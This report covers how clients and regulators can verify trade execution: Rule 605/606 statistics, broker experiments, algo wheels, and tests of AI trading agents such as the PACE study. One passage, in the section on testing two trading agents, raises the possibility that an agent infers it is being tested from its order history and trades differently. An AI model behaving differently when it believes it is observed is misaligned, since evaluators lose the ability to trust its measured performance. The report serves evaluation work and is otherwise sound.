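About one in 30 TradeZero market orders filled at a worse price than the NBBO, compared with one in 1,400 Altruist orders. This doesn't establish that the same order would have done better at Altruist, because the two brokers' customers may trade different stocks and the figures come from different quarters. Altruist also compares fills with the NBBO at the time it routes an order, so its figures leave out any price movement between receiving and routing the order. Neither broker's percentages measure the size of the price improvements.

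Fidelity, a much larger broker, uses the same range of 100 to 1,999 shares for its own statistics and includes only venues that receive at least 2% of its volume. At $50 a share, the smallest order in that range is worth $5,000, so the statistics don't cover the orders of a client whose agent buys $300 of stock at a time.

The amended Rule 605 replaces these choices with common definitions. In June 2026, before the amended rule applied, FINRA's *NMS Stock Order Execution Information (SEC Rule 605 Reports)* listed 55 dealers and only one broker among the firms reporting through it.

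### What the routing reports add

A Rule 606 report shows where a broker sends its customers' orders and what the venues pay for them. Robinhood Financial's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) names the trading firms that received most of its stock orders in April 2026. Their payments that month total about $26 million, which is 80% of what Robinhood's clearing affiliate collected from them on these orders. For market orders in S&P 500 stocks, the largest of these firms, Virtu, paid the broker an average of 77 cents per hundred shares, or about $3 for an order of 400. The client would gain a similar amount, $4, from a price improvement of one cent per share on that order, although payments vary considerably with the stock's price and spread.

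The routing report doesn't give the prices customers got. Until brokers had to publish their own Rule 605 reports, an outsider had to combine the two sources to estimate a broker's execution quality. If a broker sent half its orders to a firm with an E/Q of 0.3 and half to one with 0.5, the estimate for the broker was 0.4. This method works only if each firm treats every broker's orders alike. In an experiment with about 85,000 orders, Schwarz and colleagues found that firms treat different brokers' orders differently.

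Customers can also request routing and execution information about their own orders from the preceding six months, according to Fidelity's *SEC Rule 606*. This shows which venue received each order and when it traded, so a client can check part of an agent's account of its trading, but it doesn't show what the agent could have done instead. Under Rule 606, customers who give a broker at least $1 million a month in not-held orders can request a detailed report on how the broker handled them, but clients who give the same discretion to an AI agent have no comparable right.

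### What the averages hide

Reporting by broker removes some of the averaging, but each broker's figures still combine all its customers. Suppose a broker's human customers get an average E/Q of 0.40 and its clients' agents get 0.80. If agents place 5% of the orders, at similar sizes and spreads, the broker's overall E/Q is 0.42. A reader could not tell from that figure that clients using agents were paying twice the effective spread that human customers paid.

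Differences in the orders can also produce a misleading ranking. Global Trading's *HRT takes retail execution-quality crown in slower August market* used older Rule 605 data to compare trading firms that serve retail brokers. Hudson River Trading had the lowest median E/Q, 0.315, followed by Susquehanna at 0.335. Global Trading warned that the lead might reflect the stocks, order types and sizes these firms prefer to handle.

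Robinhood's routing report supports that warning. It shows how the broker divided its orders in S&P 500 stocks in April 2026, including those it sent to G1 Execution Services, which belongs to Susquehanna:

| Trading firm | Share of market orders | Share of limit orders that could trade at once |
|---|---|---|
| Virtu | 28.6% | 45.6% |
| Citadel Securities | 23.2% | 35.7% |
| G1 | 21.8% | 0.7% |
| Jane Street | 11.1% | 17.4% |
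| Hudson River Trading | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The two leaders in the E/Q ranking received almost no limit orders of this kind from Robinhood. The table covers one broker in a different month, so it can't explain the ranking by itself, but it shows how much the orders sent to each firm can differ. The detailed files let a reader compare more closely matched orders, though one broker's customers may still tend to trade at busier times of day.

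Published statistics may omit some orders altogether. Robinhood Financial treats orders for fractional shares, orders for a dollar amount and overnight orders as not held, and leaves them out of its routing percentages. If it applies the same label in its Rule 605 reports, those orders will be missing there too, despite the SEC's decision to include fractional shares. An agent told to "put $200 into an index fund every Friday" would naturally place a dollar-amount order. FINRA has said it is concerned about brokers labeling small retail orders as not held when customers expect an immediate fill. It has also seen brokers put blanket provisions in account agreements that treat such orders as not held.

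For a larger order, the reports leave out most of what an agent decides. The order for 10,000 shares cost the client $1,400, including $480 of trading costs. A broker's report would cover only part of that $480, because each child order is measured from its own starting midpoint. A broker could fill every child order at the midpoint, for a perfect E/Q of 0, while the agent's poor timing cost the client hundreds of dollars.

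### Orders that agents place

Neither Rule 605 nor Rule 606 requires a firm to separate orders placed by AI agents from orders placed by people. Rule 605 reports group orders by stock, type and size, and Rule 606 reports group them by type, venue and whether the stock is in the S&P 500. Brokers could easily separate agents' orders, at least where agents trade in dedicated accounts, as they do at Robinhood. A broker could run its Rule 605 calculation once for those accounts and once for the others, and publish both results.

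The contracts behind payment for order flow come closest to distinguishing people's orders from those of algorithms. Trading firms pay for retail orders because private investors rarely know where a price is about to go, which makes their orders safer to fill than a professional's. Ally (2026) states in its routing report that one firm, StoneX, pays it only if it regularly attests that "substantially all" its orders are retail. The report describes retail orders as coming from natural persons, not from trading algorithms or other computerized methods. Robinhood Securities (2026) also attests that its orders are retail when trading firms ask, but it doesn't give StoneX's definition.

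An order that a language model chooses and submits for a private investor fits that description badly. The money belongs to a natural person, but a computerized method generated the order. If agents place 1% of a broker's orders, "substantially all" is probably still true. That claim would be hard to defend at 20%, the share Moomoo's US chief executive forecast for his firm. The parties could then widen the definition, or the broker could identify agents' orders and send them separately. Sending them separately would finally produce data on how well they fill, but the trading firms might also offer them worse prices.

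Regulators have more detailed data in the Consolidated Audit Trail, a confidential database that tracks each order through brokers and venues. In November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the database after complaints about its cost and governance. Brokers would report substantially the same information as they do now, so the proposal isn't meant to introduce labels for agents' orders.

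### The proposal to end the trade-through rule

Most of the published statistics depend on the NBBO, and a June 2026 SEC proposal could change how useful the NBBO is. The trade-through rule, Rule 611, stops a venue from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. In an example from Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026), Exchange A displays shares for sale at $29.99, so Exchange B can't sell the same stock at $30.00 without first sending an order to take the shares at $29.99. The rule protects only the best quote on each exchange, and only if that quote is for at least a standard unit of shares.

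The SEC adopted the trade-through rule by a 3–2 vote in 2005 to encourage investors to display their orders. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, dissented, arguing that the rule would restrict competition and could prevent customers from getting the best execution. National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) summarizes the case for ending it. Once a new exchange displays a protected quote, the rest of the market has to connect to it, directly or indirectly, and pay for the connection and the exchange's data. The SEC believes this has produced too many exchanges, and argues that brokers' duty of best execution will protect customers without the rule.

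Corso (2026) reported in *Exchanges Ask SEC To Delay Trade-Through Rule Withdrawal* that some of the largest exchanges had asked the SEC to wait to withdraw the trade-through rule until it had considered the effects on the wider market. In October, Gayed (2026) reported in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that a senior SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. Gayed thinks the bigger fight is over fees, since the SEC also plans to revise the cap on what exchanges charge for access to their quotes.

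If the rule against fills at prices worse than the best quotes ends, Rule 605 reports will become one of the few public signs of such fills. Suppose the best bid is $29.97 and the best offer is $29.99, and a client buys at $30.00. The effective spread is twice the fill's two-cent distance from the midpoint, or four cents. The quoted spread is two cents, so the ratio of effective to quoted spread (E/Q) is 2. But averages could easily hide this fill. If 99 other clients get an E/Q of 0.4 at the same quoted spread, the average for all 100 is 0.416.

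The benchmark could also become easier to beat. If investors display fewer orders once their quotes lose protection, the NBBO will widen. If a client buys at $50.01 when the midpoint is $50.00 and the spread is four cents, the fill has an E/Q of 0.5 and a price improvement of one cent. If the spread widens to eight cents around the same midpoint, the same fill has an E/Q of 0.25 and a price improvement of three cents. Both statistics improve, though the client pays the same price. The effective spread is two cents in both cases, so it would be worth reading alongside E/Q if the rule ends. Spreads may not widen, because investors would still have reasons to display orders, including the rebates that many exchanges pay.

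### What FINRA asked about best execution

The proposal prompted FINRA to reconsider its guidance on best execution. In Regulatory Notice 26-15, published in July 2026, FINRA asked for comments by 25 September on nine areas of guidance. It doesn't expect to change the text of its rule. Several of its questions directly concern how to verify execution.

FINRA asks whether the NBBO will remain an important benchmark when no rule protects it, and what could replace it. It mentions TWAP and VWAP over short periods, which depend less than the NBBO on any single quote. It also asks how firms judge fills where there is no NBBO, as in overnight trading. Finally, it raises the possibility of safe harbors, under which a broker would automatically satisfy its best-execution duty if, for example, it met a specified benchmark on a large order. A safe harbor based on VWAP would reward brokers for trading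 heavily enough to move it, unless the rule limited their share of the volume.

A broker may currently review its execution in aggregate every quarter, but FINRA expects an order-by-order review when a broker fills an order from its own inventory. FINRA asks whether to keep that requirement, and when such reviews are practical for other orders. Reviewing each order would reveal one bad fill among 100, which an average can hide. FINRA also asks whether a smart order router, the software that picks a venue for each order, could itself count as the order-by-order review. The same software would then both choose the venue and serve as the check on that choice. A router that lacks a data feed from one exchange can't detect a better price there, so a later comparison with independent data would still be necessary.

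Rule 605 doesn't apply to options, so FINRA also asks what information brokers use to judge options fills. Robinhood now lets agents trade options, which often have much wider spreads than shares in large companies, so the execution reports are missing where an agent's mistakes could cost the most.

FINRA asks only a few questions about AI in the notice. It asks whether brokers use AI to handle, route or execute orders, how they use it, and whether those that don't use it plan to. It also asks whether it should offer best execution guidance specific to AI. The introduction mentions large language models and other generative tools but leaves full consideration of the subject for later.

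These questions all concern AI that brokers use, not agents that clients connect to their brokerage accounts. Guidance that followed them closely would apply to software that chooses a venue for an order, but not to the software that decided to send the order at 9:31. Even for brokers' own AI, quarterly averages can hide a decline in execution quality. If a broker replaces its routing model halfway through the quarter, the average combines the old model's fills with the new one's, and a serious deterioration could look slight.

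### Why Europe dropped its reports

The European Union has moved in the opposite direction from the United States. From 2018, a law called MiFID II required trading venues to publish quarterly files on price, cost, speed and the likelihood of execution for each financial instrument, including prices at set times of day. It also required brokers and other investment firms to publish a yearly list of their top five venues for each class of instrument, with an assessment of the execution they had obtained.

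The EU suspended the venue reports in 2021 and abolished both kinds of report in a 2024 directive. Lawmakers concluded that people rarely read the venue reports and couldn't use them to make meaningful comparisons. Lawmakers also expected a "consolidated tape", a single feed of trades from across the EU's markets, to provide better evidence of best execution. Britain, which had inherited the same rules, dropped both reports at the end of 2021.

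An EU firm must still take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result for its clients, which for retail clients means the best total of price and costs. It must monitor how well its arrangements work and, if a client asks, demonstrate that it followed its execution policy on that client's orders. The EU has also banned payment for retail clients' order flow, and a temporary exception for some countries ended in June 2026.

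A European client of an AI agent therefore has fewer public statistics than an American one, but can demand an answer from the firm about a particular order. That answer covers what the firm did after it received the order, so, like the Rule 605 reports, it leaves out the agent's earlier decisions. Europe's experience also suggests that few private investors will ever open the detailed American files. The new summaries may help, and so may the agents, because a language model that can read a client's portfolio can also download several brokers' files and compare the rows for the stocks the client trades.

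When a firm reports a trade to EU regulators, it must identify the person or algorithm within the firm that was responsible for executing it, which the American public reports don't show. If the firm also made the investment decision, it must identify the person or algorithm responsible for that too. The reports are confidential, and these fields cover only people and algorithms inside the firm. If a client's own agent decides to sell 427 shares and sends the order to a broker, these fields won't identify the agent.

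## Live experiments that compare intermediaries side by side

An experimenter can compare how two brokers execute the same order by sending it to both at the same moment. The brokers' published averages don't allow this comparison. Schwarz and colleagues, in a 2025 *Journal of Finance* paper, used this method with 85,000 market orders through six accounts at five brokers. It requires no access to internal records, and a client could adapt it to compare two trading agents.

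### Identical orders in six accounts

In a letter to the SEC, Huang and Schwarz (2026) recall that they were testing a way to spot private investors' trades in market data when they noticed that brokers were giving them different prices. To measure the differences, the team chose 128 stocks that covered a wide range of prices, company sizes, volatility and liquidity, and added ten popular or very large ones, such as Tesla and Apple. Between December 2021 and June 2022, they repeatedly bought about $100 of a stock in several accounts at once and sold it about half an hour later. They randomized when each stock would trade and which broker would receive its order first.

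Because every account traded the same stock at the same time, no broker could look good merely by having easier orders. The team removed the market's movement by subtracting the return on the actual trades from the midpoint's return over the same half hour. Suppose they bought at $50.01 when the midpoint was $50.00, and sold at $50.19 when it was $50.20. The midpoint gained 0.40% and they gained 0.36%, so the round trip cost 0.04%. The averages, which exclude commissions, were:

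| Account | Price improvement (share of quoted spread) | Price improvement (cents a share) | Payment for order flow (cents a share) | Round-trip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2% | 7.84 | 0.099 | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 36.1% | 5.60 | 0.180 | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | 35.8% | 6.54 | 0 | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 26.8% | 4.44 | 0.215 | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5% | 3.56 | not available | 0.44% |
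| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8% | 2.78 | 0 | 0.46% |

A fill at the midpoint would count as 50%, so TD Ameritrade's customers paid almost none of the spread. The costs in the last column are high partly because the sample included many thinly traded stocks, and half the trades had quoted spreads above 0.28%. In a $50 stock with a four-cent spread, the same percentages would make a round trip in 400 shares cost about $0.90 at TD Ameritrade and $10 at Interactive Brokers Pro, a difference few customers would notice. The professors used their own money and lost about $23,000 in all, according to *Study finds 'astonishing' differences in brokers' pricing of stock trades* (Miller, 2022).

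In a separate trial described in Wharton's *Research Spotlight*, Levy sent orders for random stocks to random brokers at random times. With only about 1,000 trades, the trial also found more price improvement at TD Ameritrade than at Robinhood.

### One trading firm, two prices

Schwarz and colleagues found that trading firms gave TD Ameritrade's and Robinhood's customers different prices for the same trade. They placed the same orders at both brokers and requested the routing records to see which firms filled them. TD Ameritrade's price improvement was higher by 22.5% of the spread on average, both when different firms filled the two orders and when the same firm filled both. The choice of firm therefore explained none of the gap.

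Customers could not have learned this from the reports available at the time. Most of these orders were too small to be included in the Rule 605 reports, and anyone who combined a firm's averages with a broker's routing report would have predicted that the firm gave every broker the same price.

The broker-level reports that began in 2026 should reveal gaps between brokers, but they still don't show how each trading firm treats each broker. That matters because, as Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) found in *Who is Minding the Store?*, the cheaper trading firms attracted more orders from brokers whose orders are costly to fill. Suppose one firm has an E/Q of 0.2 on easy orders and 0.6 on hard ones, and a second firm has 0.3 and 0.7. If 80% of the first firm's orders are hard and only 20% of the second's are, their averages are 0.52 and 0.38. The first firm looks more expensive even though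 it is cheaper on both kinds of order.

When the results came out, one of the brokers and some regulators' employees blamed them on delays between the orders. Because the orders were sent in random sequence, this was easy to check, and being second, third or later in line changed price improvement by no more than 0.2% of the spread. Huang and Schwarz also asked a FINRA employee how six different prices could all be best execution. The employee answered that the rule let each broker design its own way of judging execution.

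For shares, payment for order flow is too small to explain the differences in price improvement between brokers. Robinhood's customers got 3.4 cents a share less price improvement than TD Ameritrade's, while Robinhood received only about a tenth of a cent a share more in payments. Fidelity and Interactive Brokers Pro received no payments for these orders, yet their results differed widely.

The professors found better, though indirect, evidence for a different cause. A trading firm tends to lose money when it fills orders from people who know where the price is going, or who all buy the same stock at once, so it may offer worse prices to brokers with many such customers. The professors couldn't see the brokers' other orders, so they estimated how much buying there was around each of their own trades. Price improvement differed between minutes of light and heavy buying by 31% of the spread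 on purchases and 36% on sales, at least as much as it differed between the best and worst brokers. If this explanation is right, a broker whose customers' agents all trim their holdings in the same minute could get worse prices for all its customers.

The same design produced a different result for options. In about 7,000 orders at six brokers in 2024, Huang and Schwarz found that price improvement ranged from 51.5% of the spread at Vanguard, which took no payments, to 7.2% at Robinhood, which took the most. Across the six brokers, the correlation between payments and price improvement was −0.91. The payments for options are large enough to matter, but they may not be the whole cause, because the sample of brokers is small and the professors randomized the orders, not the payments.

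### Whether test orders resemble real ones

Robinhood's response to the options study allows a rare comparison between test orders and customers' orders. Its records of all customers' orders in the same options showed an average price improvement of 9.3%, compared with 7.2% in the test. The test therefore slightly understated Robinhood's price improvement, although Robinhood would still have ranked last with the higher figure. CCMR's *Empirical Research on U.S. Retail Options Markets*, a staff report from a research group on financial regulation, objected that the study had used only market orders. Huang and Schwarz reply that orders able to trade immediately made up 62% of the retail volume they could measure, and that limit orders of this kind fared much like market orders.

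The ranking of brokers can also reverse when the test orders differ from the client's. Fidelity clearly beat Robinhood on whole shares, but when Schwarz and colleagues bought fractional shares, Robinhood's price improvement was 43.6% of the spread and Fidelity's was 13.9%. A client whose agent invests $200 every Friday would have picked the wrong broker by relying on the whole-share results.

Huang and colleagues suggest that such differences could arise when a broker judges trading firms mainly on one kind of order, which gives the firms an incentive to improve prices on those orders and recover the money on the rest. In a follow-up that extended the experiment to about 150,000 trades, they found that four of six brokers consistently sent more of the test orders to the more expensive firms. In a simulation, sending every order to the previous month's cheapest firm cut the average E/Q by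 34%. This assumes the firms wouldn't change their prices in response. The brokers may also have been choosing firms with larger orders in mind, which the experiment barely covered.

### How institutions randomize their orders

A pension fund can't use this design for its large orders. If it wanted 400,000 shares and sent the full order to each of two brokers, it would end up with 800,000. Many institutions instead use an "algo wheel", software that assigns each order to one of several brokers or trading algorithms, often at random. A trader choosing the broker might give the hardest orders to the most trusted one, whose results would then look the worst. Jeffrey Estella, a former head of equity trading at the asset manager MFS, says in Global Trading's *Trading Smarter With Algo Wheels* that randomization removes the trader's bias from the choice.

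Random assignment gives each broker a similar mix of stocks, order sizes and market conditions if there are enough orders, but a few dozen are too few. Markets Media's *As the Algo Wheel Turns* warns against combining orders that trade at different speeds, since an order that takes a larger share of the market's volume usually moves the price more. It also recommends separating exchange-traded funds from individual shares and measuring costs relative to the spread.

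The arrival price can also be a misleading benchmark. *Bayesian Trading Cost Analysis and Ranking of Broker Algorithms* (2019) recommends using other measures alongside it, so that a client doesn't mistake a favorable market trend for a broker's skill.

Samples are often small. ITG, a broker that operated such a wheel, told Markets Media that ranking brokers typically takes at least three months of trades. Some institutions divide a wheel into five slots and split the fifth slot among five new brokers. If the slots are equal, each new broker gets 40 of every 1,000 orders.

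Eisler and Muhle-Karbe (2024), in *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost*, calculated that even 1,000 orders can be too few to measure a broker's spread cost reliably. They modeled a broker that buys 2,000 stock-index futures contracts over a full trading day. The spread costs the client $50,000, but price movements give the total cost a standard deviation of about $2.9 million. After 1,000 such orders, the estimated spread cost has a t-statistic of only 0.54, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. The client would need about 13,000 orders to reach that threshold.

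They propose comparing the broker's prices with the average midpoint while the order was trading, which cuts the standard deviation to about $450,000 and the number of orders needed to roughly 300. However, those midpoints already include most of the broker's own market impact, so the comparison mainly measures the spread cost. Impact needs a separate estimate, which they make more precise by giving more weight to price changes early in the order, when impact grows fastest.

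Most clients who use a wheel eventually send more orders to the brokers with better results, which saves money but can distort later comparisons. If a broker's share rises from 20% to 60% just as the market becomes volatile, most of its orders will come from the period when trading costs more. Comparing brokers within each period, and then averaging the results, removes this distortion.

A broker on a wheel can also skew the comparison, because it knows that the client is ranking it and usually knows on what measure. It can assign its best staff to a trial or tailor its trading to the benchmark used in the ranking. The professors' experiment was less exposed to this problem because, as Huang and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper, trading firms see which broker sent an order but not which customer placed it.

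AHL, a London hedge fund, also used random assignment to compare human traders with computer algorithms. For a year, it randomly allocated orders in ten stock-index futures markets to one or the other. Bojinov and Shephard (2017) used the data in *Time series experiments and causal estimands* to develop a way of analyzing orders that may affect one another. For example, if a human handles Monday's order and moves the price, the algorithm may trade at a different price on Tuesday as a result. Three orders can be allocated in eight possible sequences, each of which could lead to different costs, and the fund observes only one.

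A randomization test uses the experiment's random assignment to check whether a difference in cost between intermediaries could be due to chance. The analyst redraws the assignments many times on a computer, recalculates the difference each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed difference. If that rarely happens, chance is a poor explanation. The test doesn't require slippage to follow a bell curve, which is helpful because it usually doesn't.

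### Project Deal

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has randomized AI agents in a similar way, though in an office marketplace rather than a securities market. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes how agents traded 69 employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

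Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and employees exchanged the goods from only one run. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). The average price was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that these figures may overstate Opus's advantage at haggling, because the agents determined which deals took place and Opus may have found better opportunities.

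The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 preferred those of the Haiku run. This sample is too small to tell whether the split reflects chance or a modest real preference.

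A used bike has no displayed bid and offer, so its price depends heavily on negotiation. Two models that send a market order for the same well-known stock at the same moment should get nearly the same price, and a gap of 12% or 13% would be very surprising. But if people can miss a gap that large in the price of their own belongings, a client is unlikely to notice one of 5 basis points.

### A test for two trading agents

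A client could combine the professors' simultaneous orders with Anthropic's comparison of models:

1. Give each agent its own account at the same broker, with the same account type, cash, tools and permissions. Otherwise the test may measure the accounts and not the agents.
2. Write the instructions in advance, using the stocks and order sizes that the client really trades. Fix the benchmark, the deadline, the treatment of unbought shares and the number of orders.
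3. Use a simple program to send both agents each instruction, choosing at random which one receives it first. Start a new session each time, so that neither agent can learn from earlier orders.
4. Have the program, not the agents, sell both positions at the same time. Test sales separately. If one agent buys while the other sells, they may trade with each other, which could look like an illegal wash trade.
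5. Subtract one agent's slippage from the other's for each pair of orders, and check the result against chance. If the agents are equally good, the probability that either one wins all of ten pairs is 1 in 512.

The test is affordable but may not pay for itself. The earlier sample-size calculation gives 196 pairs for detecting a difference of 2 basis points, if the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 basis points. With $300 orders and a spread of 8 basis points, buying and selling at the displayed quotes would cost about $94 in total. The better agent would save the client 6 cents an order, so the client would need almost 1,600 more orders to recover the cost. A consumer magazine or a broker could justify the test more easily, because thousands of clients could use the result.

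Those numbers apply only if the two agents trade at nearly the same time. Suppose instead that each agent chooses when to trade, and they typically trade an hour apart. A stock with a daily volatility of 2% moves about 78 basis points in a typical hour, so detecting the same difference would take about 12,000 pairs. The test therefore works well for comparing how agents place an order but poorly for comparing when they choose to trade.

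The two agents' orders can also interfere with each other. The professors found that going second made almost no difference for $100 orders, but limit orders are more susceptible. If both agents bid $49.99 and only one seller arrives, the agent at the front of the queue gets the shares, and the other appears to have failed at an order it might have filled alone. Randomizing which agent receives the instruction first helps, but not much if one model always responds faster. The client could check for interference by giving some instructions to only one agent, chosen at random, and seeing whether each agent does better without the other.

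An agent may also behave differently during a test. If an account contains only small, identical purchases, all sold within the hour, a language model that reads the order history could infer that it is being tested. The client can make this less likely by not mentioning the test and by mixing the test orders with ordinary ones. To find out whether knowing about the test changes how the agents trade, the client could tell them about it for a random half of the orders. The results apply only to the versions tested, and a developer may replace a model before the test is finished.

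Large orders are the hardest to test. A $300 order is too small to show whether an agent can split 10,000 shares well, and Schwarz and colleagues checked their results only up to $5,000. Sending the full order to both agents doubles the quantity, which by the square-root rule raises the price impact by about 41%. Splitting the order between them avoids the extra impact but hides the difference in their performance, because a careless agent that pushes the price up makes the careful one pay more too. The remaining option is to assign each whole order to one agent at random, as an algo wheel does, but few clients have the thousands of large orders this requires.

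## Tests of AI agents in simulated and replayed markets

Researchers can test an agent on thousands of large orders in a simulated market, while few clients have that many. The agent receives an instruction, such as to buy 10,000 shares, and decides how to trade. A program calculates the fills, so the test requires only computing time. Researchers can also give several agents the same order without any of them raising the price for the others. But the researchers choose the rule that determines the fills, and a rule that is too favorable can make a poor agent look good.

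### How a test fills an order

In a replay test, the agent trades against recorded market data that don't react to it. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, describe several versions. They give an example of an order book, the list of orders waiting on an exchange. The best bid is $585.33, and sellers are offering 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98 and another 200 at $586.10. If an agent sends a market order for 500 shares, its cost depends on the fill rule:

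| Fill rule | Average price | Cost against the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the midpoint | $585.64 | 0 bp |
| Everything at the best offer | $585.94 | 5.2 bp |
| Each offer in turn, until the order is complete | $585.99 | 6.0 bp |

Balch and colleagues use the last rule in their test. They rebuilt an hour of trading from 86,615 recorded messages, and the agent's order removes shares from the rebuilt book as a real order would. But the recorded traders can't respond, for example by raising their offers after seeing someone buy 500 shares. Balch and colleagues warn that a strategy developed this way may do worse in a market where other traders do respond.

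Limit orders are harder to replay because their fills depend on their place in the queue. If 2,000 shares are already waiting to buy at $49.99 and sellers sell only 1,500 at that price, an agent at the back of the queue gets nothing. A test that counts any trade at $49.99 as a fill would record the agent's whole order as filled.

An interactive simulator replaces the recorded traders with programs that respond to the agent's orders. Balch and colleagues use hundreds of "zero intelligence" agents, which place largely random orders around a rough estimate of the stock's value. The cost of a large purchase then depends on how these programs behave, and it is unclear whether they behave like real traders.

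Some researchers use a broker's practice account instead, as in *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026). The account runs in real time, so the model can't have seen the outcome during training, but no order reaches the market and the fills are still simulated. Simulated fills can greatly understate trading costs. *LiveOption* (2026) compares a simulator's fills with real quotes for options that expire the same day. The simulator charged no slippage in 73.4% of cases and a hundredth of a cent in the rest. The quantities were realistic, since the displayed size covered the order in 99.75% of fills, but the prices left out nearly all of the spread.

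A lenient test can still rule out a bad agent, because an agent that loses to a simple schedule when trading is almost free is unlikely to beat it in a real market. A good result is harder to interpret, and the best example so far is a system called PACE.

### PACE: a language model that splits orders

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* as the first systematic study of language models that carry out large orders rather than choose investments. Their system, Plan-Ahead Controlled Execution (PACE), starts from an even schedule and lets a model adjust it in two stages.

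A "Planner" acts once, when the order arrives. It reads recent prices and volumes, divides the available time into five-minute slots, and gives each slot a score from −1 to 1. A higher score means that more of the order should trade in that slot. The Planner also states its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. With N slots, the formula for each slot's share of the order is:

Share = (1 − 0.3c) × 1/N + 0.3c × e^(slot's score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all slots)

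The first part of the formula is the even schedule, and the second is the model's preference. For an order to sell 6,000 shares in half an hour, the even schedule has six slots of 1,000 shares each. If the model gives the first slot a score of 1 and the others 0, with a confidence of 0.5, it sells about 1,167 shares in the first slot and 967 in each of the others.

An "Executor" then adjusts the order every minute, using the latest prices and the Planner's view to choose a quantity between 50% and 150% of the even amount. If the even amount is 200 shares, it can sell between 100 and 300.

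These limits keep PACE close to the even schedule. The Planner can put at most about 1,774 of the 6,000 shares in one slot, even at full confidence, so it can't ruin an order by selling everything in the opening minute, as an agent without such limits could.

Shen and colleagues tested PACE on recorded quotes from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange for April 2026. For each trading day they generated ten random orders of 100 to 10,000 shares. Every order started at 10:30 and had between 10 minutes and an hour to finish. They compared PACE with an even (TWAP) schedule, an Almgren–Chriss schedule that trades faster at the start, and two machine-learning models, XGBoost and LSTM, trained on the previous three months. The costs below are in basis points, measured against the average midpoint while the order was open:

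| Method | Trading at once at the displayed quote | Waiting with limit orders |
|---|---|---|
| TWAP | 3.28 | 4.99 |
| Almgren–Chriss | 2.93 | 4.74 |
| XGBoost | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| LSTM | 2.91 | 4.75 |
| PACE with GPT-5.4 | 2.76 | 4.49 |
| PACE with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 2.26 | 3.92 |

When PACE with DeepSeek traded at once, it cost 1.02 basis points less than TWAP (95% interval 0.15 to 2.12) and 0.65 less than the best of the other methods. With GPT-5.4, the gain over TWAP was 0.52, and its interval started at zero. The Planner alone gained 0.66 and the Executor alone 0.40. Orders tended to go better when the Planner's confidence was higher, but confidence and the order's characteristics together explained at most 4% of the variation in results.

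Every method did worse with limit orders, perhaps partly because of the fill rule. A limit order to buy filled only when the best offer fell to its price. In a real market, it can also fill when a seller accepts the bid without the quotes moving, so the test left out some favorable fills. Any shares still unfilled in the final minute had to trade at the displayed quote, which was expensive.

The models were cheap to run. DeepSeek cost about $30 for all 1,680 runs, or less than two cents per run. The average order was worth about $21,000, so a gain of 1.02 basis points saved about $2.16 per order.

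### How far to trust the PACE result

Shen and colleagues estimate that a fund trading $100 billion a year could save about $10 million by replacing TWAP with PACE. At $21,000 an order, the fund would have to place 4.7 million orders a year. A fund that size would place much larger orders, which the test doesn't cover.

The main test filled every order in full at the best quote, however few shares were available there, which would be less realistic for large orders. Shen and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which each order could take only the displayed quantity and the rest was canceled. PACE's advantage over TWAP fell to 0.67 basis points in that version, and they give no interval for that figure. TWAP's cost also fell, from 3.28 to 3.08 basis points, which is odd for a stricter rule. One possible explanation is that the canceled shares would have been expensive to trade and dropped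 out of the average. The published results for this version don't include completion rates, so readers can't check that explanation.

Neither version includes market impact, which would hurt PACE more than TWAP because PACE trades less evenly. Suppose impact grows in proportion to trading speed, like the temporary impact in Almgren and Chriss's model, and costs 4 basis points on an even schedule. It would cost 5 on a schedule that trades at one and a half times the even rate in half the minutes and at half the even rate in the others. The extra basis point would cancel almost the whole gain. Impact is probably well below 4 basis points for a $21,000 order in a busy stock, but it could easily exceed that for an order worth several million dollars.

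The test also ignores the time the model takes to answer: each order fills at the same quotes the model used for its decision. DeepSeek ran at a high reasoning setting, which can take many seconds. If PACE's gain comes from predicting the next few minutes, a delay would reduce it.

The 1,680 runs cover only 210 different orders (ten a day for 21 trading days), each repeated eight times. The repetition showed that the model was consistent, with an average cost between 2.04 and 2.45 basis points in every round. But it added no new price movements, so treating the runs as 1,680 separate orders would exaggerate the evidence.

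Shen and colleagues state that they calculated the interval by resampling parent orders, but they also call the 1,680 runs "parent orders". The interval's width suggests that they resampled the 210 orders. That width implies that the gain varied by about 7 basis points from one order to the next if they resampled 210, or by about 21 if they resampled 1,680. A variation of 21 basis points is implausible because PACE stays so close to the even schedule.

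Even 210 overstates the number of independent observations, because the ten orders on each day all started at 10:30 and went through the same market movement. Evidence from 21 mornings on one exchange makes a small gain on small orders likely, but it does not establish whether PACE would save money on the orders for which execution costs matter most.

PACE's settings also need to be tested on new orders. Shen and colleagues gave the Almgren–Chriss and machine-learning methods the settings that did best, which made those methods harder to beat. But they also report how PACE's settings affected its results on the April orders. If they chose PACE's settings after seeing those results, some of its gain is due to luck.

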